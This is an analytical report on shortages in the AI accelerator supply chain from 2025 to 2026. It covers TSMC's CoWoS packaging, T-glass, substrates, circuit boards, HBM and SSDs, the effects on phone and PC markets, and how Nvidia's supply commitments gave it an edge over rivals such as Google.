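Packaging is cheap by TSMC's standards. In TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Wendell Huang assigned only 10–20% of a budget of $40–42 billion, or at most $8.4 billion, to advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items together. One likely reason TSMC did not build more is that, if demand for AI fell, it could offer 3nm wafers to phone makers but would have few other customers for CoWoS. Another is that TSMC did plan large increases, and demand outgrew them. On the same call, Gokul Hariharan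 of JPMorgan reminded Wei that TSMC had spoken of doubling CoWoS capacity, and said even this did not seem to be enough. Wei gave no figure for 2026 and said TSMC was "working very hard to narrow the gap".

### A pause in 2025

TrendForce describes the shortage as continuous since 2023, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest it was interrupted in 2025. Epoch AI estimates how much CoWoS capacity Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used each quarter by multiplying their chip output by the packaging each chip needs. Their combined share of TSMC's capacity was 98% in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then fell to 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three quarters as TSMC's new lines came into use. For 2025 as a whole, it was about 87%.

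Other companies may have used some or all of the 14–17% that these four left unused in those three quarters. Broadcom and Xilinx, for example, also use CoWoS, for networking and programmable chips. The percentages are uncertain because Epoch AI divides one estimate by another. The four designers used about 90% of TSMC's capacity in the fourth quarter if capacity at the end of 2025 was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and 78% if it was at the top.

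Looking at CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L separately explains the shortage better than looking at total supply. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed tight because of Blackwell, so customers who needed CoWoS-S could probably get it for a few months. Orders from Google, Amazon, MediaTek and Nvidia then filled capacity for both versions, according to the news desk's December story, and TSMC concentrated its expansion on CoWoS-L while moving equipment to raise CoWoS-S output. TrendForce's description of the shortage as "continuous" therefore fits CoWoS-L better than CoWoS-S, because CoWoS-L has been short for as long as TSMC has made it in volume.

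### Larger interposers, fewer per wafer

Capacity in wafers also overstates how many more accelerators TSMC can finish, because interposers have grown.

Dividing the wafer's area by the interposer's gives only an upper limit on the number of interposers, because rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a circle. The approximation used earlier for processor dies is unreliable at these sizes and gives a negative number for a 14-reticle interposer, so it is better to lay the interposers out directly. The fourth column of the table does this, assuming square interposers, an unusable 3-millimetre rim, and a straight grid so that a saw can cut right across the wafer.

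| Interposer size | Area (mm²) | Wafer area ÷ interposer area | Whole interposers that fit | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 reticles | 1,287 | 54.9 | 40 | Packages with four HBM stacks, from 2016 |
| 3.3 reticles | 2,831 | 25.0 | 16 | The largest CoWoS-S; AMD's MI300 and Nvidia's Blackwell are close to this size |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,719 | 15.0 | 9 | The largest in volume production in 2026; Nvidia's Rubin |
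| 9.5 reticles | 8,151 | 8.7 | 5 | Planned for 2027 |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 | 5.9 | 2 | Planned for 2028 |

At 3.3 reticles, the 16 interposers cover 64% of the wafer. At 5.5 reticles, interposers cover 60%, and at 14 only 34%. Three 14-reticle interposers would fit side by side if each were an oblong about 86 millimetres wide and 140 long, but they would still cover only 51% of the wafer. Ahmad and colleagues say round wafers limit both the size of packages and how much of the material can be used, and CoPoS is meant to remove that limit.

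As Nvidia's interposers have grown, fewer fit on each wafer. The H100's interposer is usually estimated at about 2,500 square millimetres and Rubin's at about 4,700. On the same assumptions, a wafer holds 21 H100 interposers or 9 Rubin interposers. If TSMC had made only H100s at the end of 2023, its 14,500 wafers a month would have yielded about 305,000 packages. If it made only Rubins at the end of 2026, 125,000 wafers a month would yield 1,125,000. Wafer capacity would have grown more than eightfold, but package output less than fourfold. TSMC makes a mixture of sizes, so the actual gap between the two growth rates is smaller.

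One objection to counting packages is that a Rubin does far more work than an H100, so a customer who wanted a fixed amount of computing would need fewer Rubins. Large packages do not by themselves cause a shortage. They would have eased this one if buyers had cut their orders in proportion, but buyers wanted more packages as well as larger ones. Larger packages also waste more of the wafer's edge, and that space cannot be recovered.

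### Is the growth exponential?

TrendForce writes that each chip's use of wafers and packaging is rising "exponentially", which strictly means growing by a constant percentage each year. Readers can check this claim for packaging against TSMC's published sizes.

CoWoS-S first used high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2016, with an interposer of 1.5 reticles and four HBM stacks, according to TechPowerUp. By May 2023 the largest interposer was 3.3 reticles, as *TSMC Preps 6x Reticle Size Super Carrier Interposer for Extreme SiP Processors* (Shilov, 2023) reported, which is growth of about 12% a year. Growth was 25% a year from 2024 to 2026, when the size rose from 3.5 reticles to 5.5. TSMC (2026) plans 14 reticles for 2028, with about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks, which would mean growth of 60% a year from 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* also lists 9.5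 reticles for 2027 and a version with up to 24 stacks for 2029.

The percentage has thus risen over time, so growth is faster than exponential if the plans hold. The plans may slip, however. According to Shilov, TSMC aimed in 2023 for interposers of up to six reticles by 2025, but it reached only 5.5, in 2026.

These are also the largest sizes that TSMC offers, and customers can use smaller ones. The area of Nvidia's interposer grew by about 17% a year between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026. The number of large processor dies doubled from one to two with Blackwell and stayed at two for Rubin. "Exponentially", at least in the everyday sense of extremely fast, is an exaggeration for the chips that companies were buying in April 2026. It describes TSMC's plans for 2027 and 2028 much better, but those plans cannot explain a shortage that began in 2023.

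### Yields, prices and waiting times in late 2026

By 2026 the yield problems of early CoWoS-L were over. In April, TSMC announced that it was producing 5.5-reticle packages. In May, Yuan Li-pen, its vice president for business development, said their yield was more than 98% (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). In August, Jun He said that yields were also above 98% across several customers' products and that some reached 99%.

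TSMC reported these yields at events where it was promoting the technology, and it did not say which of the steps they cover. They are still plausible, since Epoch AI already assumed 95–99% for the older CoWoS-S. At 125,000 wafers a month and nine packages per wafer, raising the yield from 98% to 99% would add only about 11,000 packages a month, or 1%. Fixing faults can no longer add much output, so TSMC needs more production lines.

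Statements about how short CoWoS supply remained seem to conflict. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that Wei called capacity "extremely tight" in July. Less than four weeks later, He said TSMC had not fully met demand but was "getting very close". In September, Chen (2026) described packaging as in short supply in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

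Both executives could be right, because the shortage has shrunk much more as a percentage than in wafers. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* projects that the gap between supply and demand would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. Even after a year in which TSMC added some 50,000 wafers a month, a 10% gap on 125,000 wafers a month would be 12,500, almost as much as TSMC's whole CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023. In Rubin-sized packages, that would be unmet demand for more than 110,000 accelerators a month.

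By 2026, CoWoS was no longer clearly the worst bottleneck. SemiAnalysis argued that year that processor wafers and memory had become the main constraint, as packaging had been in 2023. An accelerator maker short of 3nm dies cannot use more CoWoS, so the wafer shortage may be holding down demand for packaging. If TSMC's new 3nm factories relieve the wafer shortage, some of that demand could return and add to the packaging shortage.

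The machines for new lines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, Chen (2026) reported in July in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Equipment makers were then still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them. A machine ordered that month would have arrived in February 2027 at the earliest, so the capacity TSMC had at the end of 2026 depended mostly on orders from the spring or earlier, around the time TrendForce published its report.

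Part of the delay comes from TSMC's own growth. Cliff Hou, one of its two deputy chief operating officers, said the company's demand for equipment rose 90% between the end of 2025 and July 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026). That figure covers the whole company, including chipmaking. Packaging is still much quicker to expand than 3nm production, where Wei allowed two to three years for construction alone, so CoWoS could come close to meeting demand in 2026 while 3nm could not.

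In late October TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* traces the report to TrendForce, which cited supply-chain sources and local media, and adds that TSMC had not confirmed it. At Epoch AI's $17,000 per CoWoS-L wafer and nine packages per wafer, packaging a Rubin-sized accelerator costs about $1,890, and a 20% increase would add $378. That is about twice what the reported rise in 3nm prices would add to the cost of the processor dies, but only 1–2% of the price of an accelerator that sells for $20,000 to $40,000, so few buyers would cancel an order over it.

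## Which other materials and parts ran short?

A finished CoWoS package contains parts that TSMC buys from other companies, and a server needs others. TrendForce lists five that Nvidia reserved early: T-glass, substrates, printed circuit boards, HBM and solid-state drives (SSDs). All five were scarce in 2026, but buyers had more alternatives for SSDs than for T-glass.

### T-glass

The substrate under an accelerator has a stiff core of glass cloth soaked in resin. Packages warp because silicon expands less than the substrate when heated and shrinks less when cooled. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree Celsius, and ordinary circuit-board laminate by about 15. The solder that joins them sets at roughly 220°C. As the package cools by 200 degrees, 80 millimetres of silicon shrinks by 0.05 millimetres, while the same width of laminate shrinks by 0.24.

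At the same curvature, a package twice as wide bows four times as far, because the middle of a package of width w bent into an arc of radius R rises above its edges by about w²/8R. Some of the solder joints may then fail to reach the circuit board. T-glass limits the bending because it is stiff and, when heated, expands at about the same rate as silicon, roughly half the rate of the glass in ordinary boards.

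According to TrendForce's news story *What Is Glass Fiber Fabric and Why Is T-Glass Critical* (2025), substrate makers were doubling the T-glass in the core layers of the larger substrates due in 2026, and adding layers. These increases multiply, so a substrate with 50% more area and twice as much T-glass per square centimetre needs three times as much T-glass.

Most of that cloth comes from the Japanese company Nittobo. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026), published on the same day as the April release, estimates that Nittobo has about 90% of the T-glass market and will not add capacity before mid-2027. Five months earlier, the news desk had expected an expansion to reach the market in 2026.

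Few companies supply T-glass because making it takes several difficult steps, according to DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026). The maker needs a special glass recipe and must melt the glass, draw it into fine yarn, and weave the yarn into very thin cloth. Customers must also test and approve the cloth. Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech are moving into high-end cloth, but DIGITIMES counts their new capacity as real supply only once yields have risen and customers have approved the product.

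Sources disagree about which step most limits the expansion of cloth production. Sean (2026), in the investment newsletter *What Does Nittobo Do?*, says it is the furnaces that produce the yarn. TrendForce's *Key AI Components* points to the looms, which come from a single supplier. That supplier is presumably Toyota, whose looms have over 90% of the market according to DIGITIMES's *市佔率超過9成 豐田織布機華麗轉身成AI擴產瓶頸？* (2026). A new cloth factory needs both furnaces and looms, so either could delay it.

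Nittobo planned to triple its T-glass capacity between the year that ended in March 2026 and the year ending in March 2029. In August, TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*, citing the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, quoted the company's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, as saying that "even this expansion will not be enough". In November, Nittobo added another ¥20 billion (about $127 million) and raised its goal to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026).

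Tripling in three years means growth of 44% a year. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the previous three years, and each package was using more glass. Nittobo's plan could be enough if packaging growth slows, but Hayashi evidently does not expect that.

Nittobo has not raised prices as far as the shortage would allow. In August it had nearly completed its planned increases for T-glass and had no others planned, though it might reconsider if energy stayed expensive. So, like TSMC with its 3nm wafers, it has to decide which customers get the cloth. An executive at a circuit-board maker told *Nikkei* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026. If Google did book cloth early, a different component probably held it back.

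### Substrates

Substrate makers add wiring to both sides of the glass-cloth core. They press a sheet of insulating film onto each side, harden it, drill tiny holes through it with a laser, and plate copper into the holes and across the surface. Then they repeat this for the next pair of layers. Nearly all of the film is Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), made by the Japanese food company Ajinomoto.

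Larger substrates with more layers reduce a factory's output because fewer fit on each panel, each panel goes through the process more times, and each substrate has more chances to pick up a defect. The table compares two hypothetical designs on a common panel size of 510 by 515 millimetres. In this example, the factory can run 6,000 rounds of film, drilling and plating in a given period, and 2% of the smaller substrates fail in each round. The larger substrate has 2.25 times the area, so its defect rate rises accordingly.

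| | Smaller substrate | Larger substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 × 60 mm | 90 × 90 mm |
| Substrates per panel | 64 | 25 |
| Rounds per panel | 6 | 9 |
| Panels finished | 1,000 | 667 |
| Share that work | 89% | 66% |
| Good substrates | 56,700 | 11,100 |

The same factory makes a fifth as many of the larger substrates, so a maker would need four more factories like it to ship the old number of units. Real designs differ, and makers improve their yields with practice, but this is why substrates can run short even when the number of accelerators grows slowly. TrendForce says that the substrate for Nvidia's latest accelerator, the Rubin GPU, has considerably more area and more layers than its predecessor's.

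Substrate supply is less concentrated than T-glass supply. Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan are two of the largest makers, and they have several competitors. But all of them depend on the same film and much the same glass, so a customer who changes substrate maker may run into the same shortage. Unimicron's new chairman, Sam J. Hsieh, described critical shortages of substrates and their materials, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (2026). The company was trying to secure glass fibre and equipment in Japan.

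Ibiden's announcements show how long it takes to add substrate capacity. In February it planned to spend about ¥500 billion over fiscal 2026 to 2028, with production starting in stages from fiscal 2027, according to JapanIR's *Notice Regarding Capital Investment for High-Performance IC Package Substrates* (2026). In October it announced a further ¥151 billion for AI server and CPU substrates, according to Chiang's *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029* (2026). On 30 November it allocated ¥171.5 billion ($1.07 billion) to GPU substrates at its Ono plant, with production starting in the fiscal year beginning in April 2030, according to Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026). Given that date, Ibiden probably expects demand to last beyond 2027.

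### Printed circuit boards

The finished package sits on a printed circuit board (PCB), which carries power and signals between the accelerators and the rest of the server. PCB makers buy copper-clad laminate, which is copper foil pressed onto resin and glass cloth, and etch the wiring into the copper.

The cloth's effect on the signal matters more in these boards than its resistance to heat. A signal travels through a board at the speed of light divided by the square root of the material's dielectric constant, or Dk. The board also absorbs some of the signal, and more of it at higher frequencies, so a laminate that works in one generation of servers may lose too much of the signal when the next generation doubles the data rate. Makers of AI servers therefore use "low-Dk" glass, which slows and weakens signals less.

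Nvidia's Rubin servers also need more circuit boards. TrendForce reports that Nvidia has replaced cables inside the servers with midplanes and backplanes, which are large boards that the other boards plug into.

Many companies make PCBs, so the shortage is mostly in PCB materials. Nittobo has 60–70% of the market for NER-glass, a type of low-Dk glass. In June, *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) listed T-glass-type cloth and a grade called low-Dk2 as the hardest to get. Cloth makers have also moved capacity from ordinary cloth to these grades, so buyers of cheap boards pay more because of the AI boom too. According to DIGITIMES, glass cloth rose in price more than any other PCB material in 2026, and laminate makers raised their prices almost every month.

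Laminate makers are expanding. Panasonic Industry will invest about ¥92 billion in PCB materials, capacitors for AI servers and a research centre, according to Evertiq's *Panasonic Industry to invest ¥92 billion in AI-related capacity* (2026). The added laminate capacity will help only if there is enough glass cloth to supply it.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM. They make its memory dies on the same kind of production lines as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, so they can move capacity from one to the other. But a gigabyte of HBM uses much more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

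The industry's rule of thumb is that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Part of the extra area goes to the vertical copper connections that run through each die, and to the circuits that feed thousands of data lines at once. Stacking also wastes good silicon, because a fault in one die can ruin the rest of the stack. If each die in a stack of 12 has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, the whole stack works 89% of the time (0.99¹²). With 16 dies, the figure falls to 85%.

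An accelerator with eight stacks of 36 gigabytes has 288 gigabytes of HBM. If each gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, the same wafers could have produced 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 108 phones with 8 gigabytes each. Memory makers can therefore relieve the HBM shortage fairly quickly, but only by worsening the shortage of other memory.

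Memory makers sell most HBM under contracts signed well before delivery, because each type of stack has to pass tests with the accelerator that will use it. In April, IDC (2026) reported that customers had already committed to most of the capacity for 2026 and some of it for 2027. Much of the committed capacity was for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. A company that needed more HBM in mid-2026 could not simply pay more for stacks on the open market, because few were for sale and those might not work with its chip.

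IDC forecast that DRAM revenue, including HBM, would rise by 177% in 2026 to $418.6 billion. Memory makers cannot expand output that much in a year, so most of the increase must come from higher prices and the shift to more expensive memory.

### Solid-state drives

SSDs store data on NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. In an AI server, they hold training data, copies of a model saved during training, and the model files that accelerators load before the model can respond to users. They can also hold the record of a long conversation when it no longer fits in faster memory.

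Inference, or running models for users, raised demand for large drives just as hard disks ran short. I-Connect007's *Inference AI Driving Structural Shifts in High-Capacity Storage, Nearline SSD Demand Surges* describes how cloud companies that could not get enough hard disks stored data on SSDs instead. NAND makers responded with QLC SSDs, which store four bits in each memory cell. These cost less per gigabyte than other SSDs but write data more slowly.

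TrendForce (2026) expected the combined revenue of the five largest enterprise SSD brands to double from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, reaching $37.59 billion. Average NAND prices rose by 63% in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). If enterprise SSD prices rose by the same percentage, TrendForce's forecast implies that the brands shipped about 25% more storage and that higher prices accounted for the rest of the increase.

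That makes SSDs expensive, but they are probably less of an obstacle than the other four items. Several companies make drives to common standards, and a server owner can change brands, install smaller drives or keep some data on hard disks, whereas an accelerator can't be finished without enough T-glass for its substrate.

### Output follows the scarcest part

A company that lacks one part cannot make up for it with more of another. If an accelerator needs n₁ units of one part, n₂ of a second and so on, and the company has supplies S₁, S₂ and so on, then

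accelerators finished = the smallest of S₁/n₁, S₂/n₂, S₃/n₃ …

Suppose that the industry has these supplies in a month, all of them invented for the example:

| Part | Monthly supply | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 240,000 | 2 | 120,000 accelerators |
| HBM stacks | 880,000 | 8 | 110,000 |
| Interposers | 105,000 | 1 | 105,000 |
| Substrates | 90,000 | 1 | 90,000 |

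The industry can finish 90,000 accelerators, with 60,000 dies, 160,000 HBM stacks and 15,000 interposers left over. More 3nm wafers would only add to the unused dies, much as Nvidia's H100 dies piled up in 2023 awaiting packaging. If substrate makers raised output by 30%, to 117,000 substrates, the industry would finish only 17% more accelerators, because interposers would run out at 105,000.

Output can fall even lower when buyers hold parts in the wrong proportions. Suppose company A has 60,000 of the substrates and 400,000 HBM stacks, while company B has the other 30,000 substrates and 480,000 stacks. Company A can make 50,000 accelerators before its HBM runs out, and B can make 30,000 before its substrates do. Together they make 80,000, although they could have made 90,000 by sharing their parts. Early booking helps a company most when it books every part in the right proportion, and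 a rival can lose output because it lacks one part.

IDC named HBM as the main bottleneck in April, while TrendForce emphasised 3nm wafers and CoWoS. Differences between companies' contracts help to reconcile these claims, since Nvidia could be waiting for wafers in the same month that a smaller designer is waiting for memory.

Each additional part also raises the chance of a delay. TrendForce lists seven items that Nvidia secured, including wafers and CoWoS. If each had a 90% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, all seven would arrive on time only 48% of the time. The true chance would be somewhat higher, because late T-glass often makes substrates late. A careful buyer with a substrate contract therefore also has to make sure that the maker has glass.

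### Phones and PCs

Phone makers compete with AI companies for glass as well as memory. Many phone chips sit on BT substrates, which use a different resin from ABF substrates but can contain the same T-glass. TrendForce's news desk reported that in late 2025 the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected makers of BT substrates to face T-glass shortages of 10% or more, because AI customers could pay more for it. Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate with Nittobo.

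The memory shortage has done far more damage. Supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to IDC's December forecast, as summarised in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). IDC names demand from AI data centres as the main reason for falling sales of phones and PCs. The 2025 PC figures and the average phone prices for 2025 and 2026 below are calculated from IDC's percentages.

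| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1,267 million | 1,090 million | 953 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The average phone would cost 50% more in 2027 than in 2025. Most of the lost sales are of cheap phones, where memory is a large part of the cost and buyers can't afford an increase. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million to about 180 million over those two years. That drop of 353 million is larger than the fall in the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise by about 39 million. Some of that rise will come from the same models selling for more than $200 after price increases.

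Apple is much better protected than Android phone makers. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027, to 247 million, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. The memory shortage therefore frees few 3nm wafers for AI companies. Apple would sell about 7 million fewer iPhones, and even if each would have used a 3nm processor of the size assumed earlier, that would free about 11,700 wafers, or two days of TSMC's 3nm output.

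Phone shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), and PC shipments fell by more than 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*.

IDC has also changed its date for a recovery. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 and phone shipments to grow by 2% that year. By August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) were much more pessimistic about 2026 in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. The December forecast is slightly better for 2026, at a 14% drop, but 72 million phones lower for 2027. Early buying to avoid higher prices may explain part of that shift.

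IDC now expects the memory shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028, when memory makers open new factories. AI and server customers will probably get the new supply first. IDC forecasts that phone shipments will then grow by 3.1%, which would still leave them below a billion.

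## How did Nvidia secure supply, and why did Google fall short?

TSMC and the glass maker Nittobo have both kept prices below what buyers would pay in a shortage. A company's supply of wafers or glass cloth therefore depends largely on what it agreed to buy months or years earlier.

### How companies reserve capacity

A chip designer first gives its suppliers a forecast of the wafers, packages and memory stacks it will need. The forecast helps suppliers plan, but the designer usually pays nothing if it is wrong, so a supplier that built a factory based on forecasts alone would carry all the risk.

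Suppliers therefore ask for firmer promises. With a purchase commitment, the designer agrees to buy a set quantity and may owe money even if it no longer wants the goods. With a prepayment, it pays before delivery, and the supplier can spend the money on machines. Long-term contracts fix quantities for several years. Some buyers also invest in a supplier, or pay for its equipment, in return for a claim on its output.

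A buyer can also reserve capacity that its rivals cannot use. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, planned to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the full addition is due in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the announcement.

All these arrangements move risk from the supplier to the buyer. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025 for the H20, a GPU designed for China. The US government had started requiring a licence to sell it there, which left Nvidia with stock and purchase obligations for a chip it could not ship. The parts of an accelerator have few other uses, so a buyer can rarely recover much of the money.

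How much should a company book when it doesn't know what demand will be? Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose that a chip sells for p and costs c, and that unsold chips are worthless. An extra chip earns p − c if a customer wants it and loses c if nobody does. The most profitable quantity, Q, is the one for which

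probability that demand is no more than Q = (p − c) / p

The right-hand side is the gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. Nvidia's is about 75%, so by this formula it should book enough supply to cover demand in three cases out of four, while a rival with a 40% margin should cover only two out of five.

Even with the same demand forecast, the two companies should book very different amounts. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 1 million chips and a standard deviation of 300,000, Nvidia should book parts for 1.2 million and the rival for 920,000. TrendForce credits Nvidia's early booking to its experience and its control of its supply chain, and both may have helped. But Nvidia's high margins would give it good reason to book more than its rivals even if it saw the shortage no sooner than they did.

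Google's calculation is different because it uses many TPUs itself and rents out others. A shortage of TPUs may cost Google some cloud revenue or delay its research, but it can fill part of the gap by buying GPUs from Nvidia. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia sold $48.7 billion of data-centre products, or 55% of its data-centre revenue, to "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud companies. These companies therefore still get some of the capacity that Nvidia books ahead of them, by buying Nvidia's products at the prices Nvidia charges.

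### Nvidia's commitments from 2023 to 2026

Nvidia's financial reports include the total it has agreed to pay suppliers for inventory, manufacturing capacity and long-term supply. The last column of the table shows that total divided by Nvidia's cost of revenue in the same quarter, which is roughly what it spent making the products it sold.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments (US$ billion) | Quarters of costs covered |
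|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5 | 2.2 |
| January 2024 | 16 | 3.0 |
| January 2025 | 31 | 2.9 |
| October 2025 | 50 | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | 95 | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 13.4 |

Between January 2024 and October 2025, Nvidia's commitments grew at about the same pace as its business, staying at around three quarters of costs. Nvidia was buying more each year but not booking much further ahead. In the three months to January 2026, it nearly doubled its commitments. By 26 April, four days before TrendForce's release, they were worth almost a year and a half of costs at the current rate.

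The increase had begun a little earlier. Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp* summarises an investor call on which Nvidia reported that supply commitments rose by 63% in the quarter to October 2025, while inventory rose by 32% and revenue by 22%. Commitments stood at $50 billion at the end of that quarter, so they were about $31 billion in July 2025, the same as in January. They rose by about $19 billion between nine and six months before TrendForce's release, and by another $45 billion in the following three months.

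These figures support TrendForce's claim that Nvidia booked large volumes ahead of time. But Nvidia gives a single total of $119 billion for supply and capacity, so the figures don't show how much of it is for the T-glass, 3nm wafers or CoWoS packaging on TrendForce's list.

The much larger totals from later in 2026 are weaker evidence for the claim. Nvidia attributed the rise in its commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion primarily to memory. The commitments come mainly from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026), *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, a report for the Korean news agency Yonhap. Nvidia also made these commitments after TrendForce published its release, when the memory shortage was obvious.

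The October figure comes from Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, also describes the $390 billion as supply commitments. Shilov also gives a total of $540 billion, but this includes Nvidia's commitments to its customers, so it doesn't measure how many parts Nvidia has reserved.

With its August results, Nvidia also published the years in which the $279 billion falls due. Its financial year ends in late January.

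| Period | Supply commitments due (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2027 | 92 |
| Year to January 2028 | 87 |
| Year to January 2029 | 88 |
| Year to January 2030 | 6 |
| Later | 6 |

The $92 billion due within six months is about twice Nvidia's $44.5 billion cost of revenue in the previous six. Nvidia was preparing to sell far more, and was presumably also building up stock or paying for some supplies in advance. Its inventory had already grown from $25.8 billion to $31.6 billion in one quarter as it prepared to ship Vera Rubin, the server platform built around its Rubin GPU.

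By contrast, the $87 billion committed for the following year looks low. In August Nvidia forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% that year. If revenue is about $400 billion in the year to January 2027, it would reach $680 billion the year after, with costs of about $170 billion at a 75% margin. Nvidia's July commitments covered roughly half of those costs. Although Nvidia booked earliest, it still had to find many of its supplies for 2027. It added another $111 billion of commitments by October.

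Nvidia has not secured as much supply as it could sell, either. According to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that limited supply held the growth forecast down to 70% and that customers' own forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year". If Kress meant that revenue would double, Nvidia could meet about 85% of demand. TrendForce therefore draws too sharp a contrast between a company with supplies and one without them, since Nvidia was also short of parts, though at a much higher level of output.

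Booking supply on this scale also ties up cash. Nvidia's cash flow from operations fell from $50.3 billion in the quarter to April to $24.1 billion in the next, a drop the company attributed to working capital and taxes. It had given some large customers longer to pay, and the average time to collect a bill rose from 45 days to 60. Few of Nvidia's rivals could pay suppliers early, wait longer for customers to pay, and still buy back shares in the same quarter.

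Several of Nvidia's bets could fail together. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* warns that its strategy increases its exposure to financing and counterparty risk (the risk that its partners cannot pay). Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease and that will, with limited exceptions, house only Nvidia equipment. If demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia could owe money to memory makers for parts it did not need and to landlords whose tenants could not pay.

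Nvidia's profits give it some protection. If 10% of the $390 billion became worthless, Nvidia would lose $39 billion, about half the $77.5 billion operating profit it reported for the quarter to October 2026. A smaller chip designer with thinner margins and commitments as large relative to its sales might not survive the same mistake.

### Nvidia's share of CoWoS

Analysts generally estimate that Nvidia had about 60% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. In mid-2025, Morgan Stanley forecast about the same share for 2026, with Nvidia taking 595,000 of roughly a million wafers. It expected Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google and chips for several other companies, to take about 15%, and AMD about 11%.

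UBS's estimate of 678,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2026 implies a similar share. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from 77,500 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 125,000 at the end of 2026, TSMC could process about 1.2 million wafers during the year, and Nvidia's share would be 56%. If capacity instead matched the midpoints of Epoch AI's lower ranges, the share would be 66%. Both figures may be somewhat high, because UBS estimated what Nvidia needed rather than what TSMC delivered, and other contractors may do some of that work.

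By August 2026 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity to fall. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that the bank expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 because AI agents are raising demand for processors. It attributes the shift to TSMC's growing capacity while the whole industry wants more.

Nvidia would probably still receive more wafers with a smaller share. If it went from 60% of 1.2 million wafers to 55% of 1.9 million, it would receive 1,045,000 instead of 720,000, an increase of 45%. Morgan Stanley's forecast is therefore compatible with Nvidia getting everything it booked. The forecast would count against TrendForce's account only if AMD gained capacity that Nvidia wanted and had already reserved.

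Nvidia's share of wafers also overstates its lead in finished accelerators. A wafer holds nine interposers the size of Rubin's, or 16 of the 3.3-reticle size. If Nvidia used 60% of the wafers for Rubin and its rivals used the rest for the smaller size, Nvidia would get only 46% of the packages, although each of its packages would contain more silicon.

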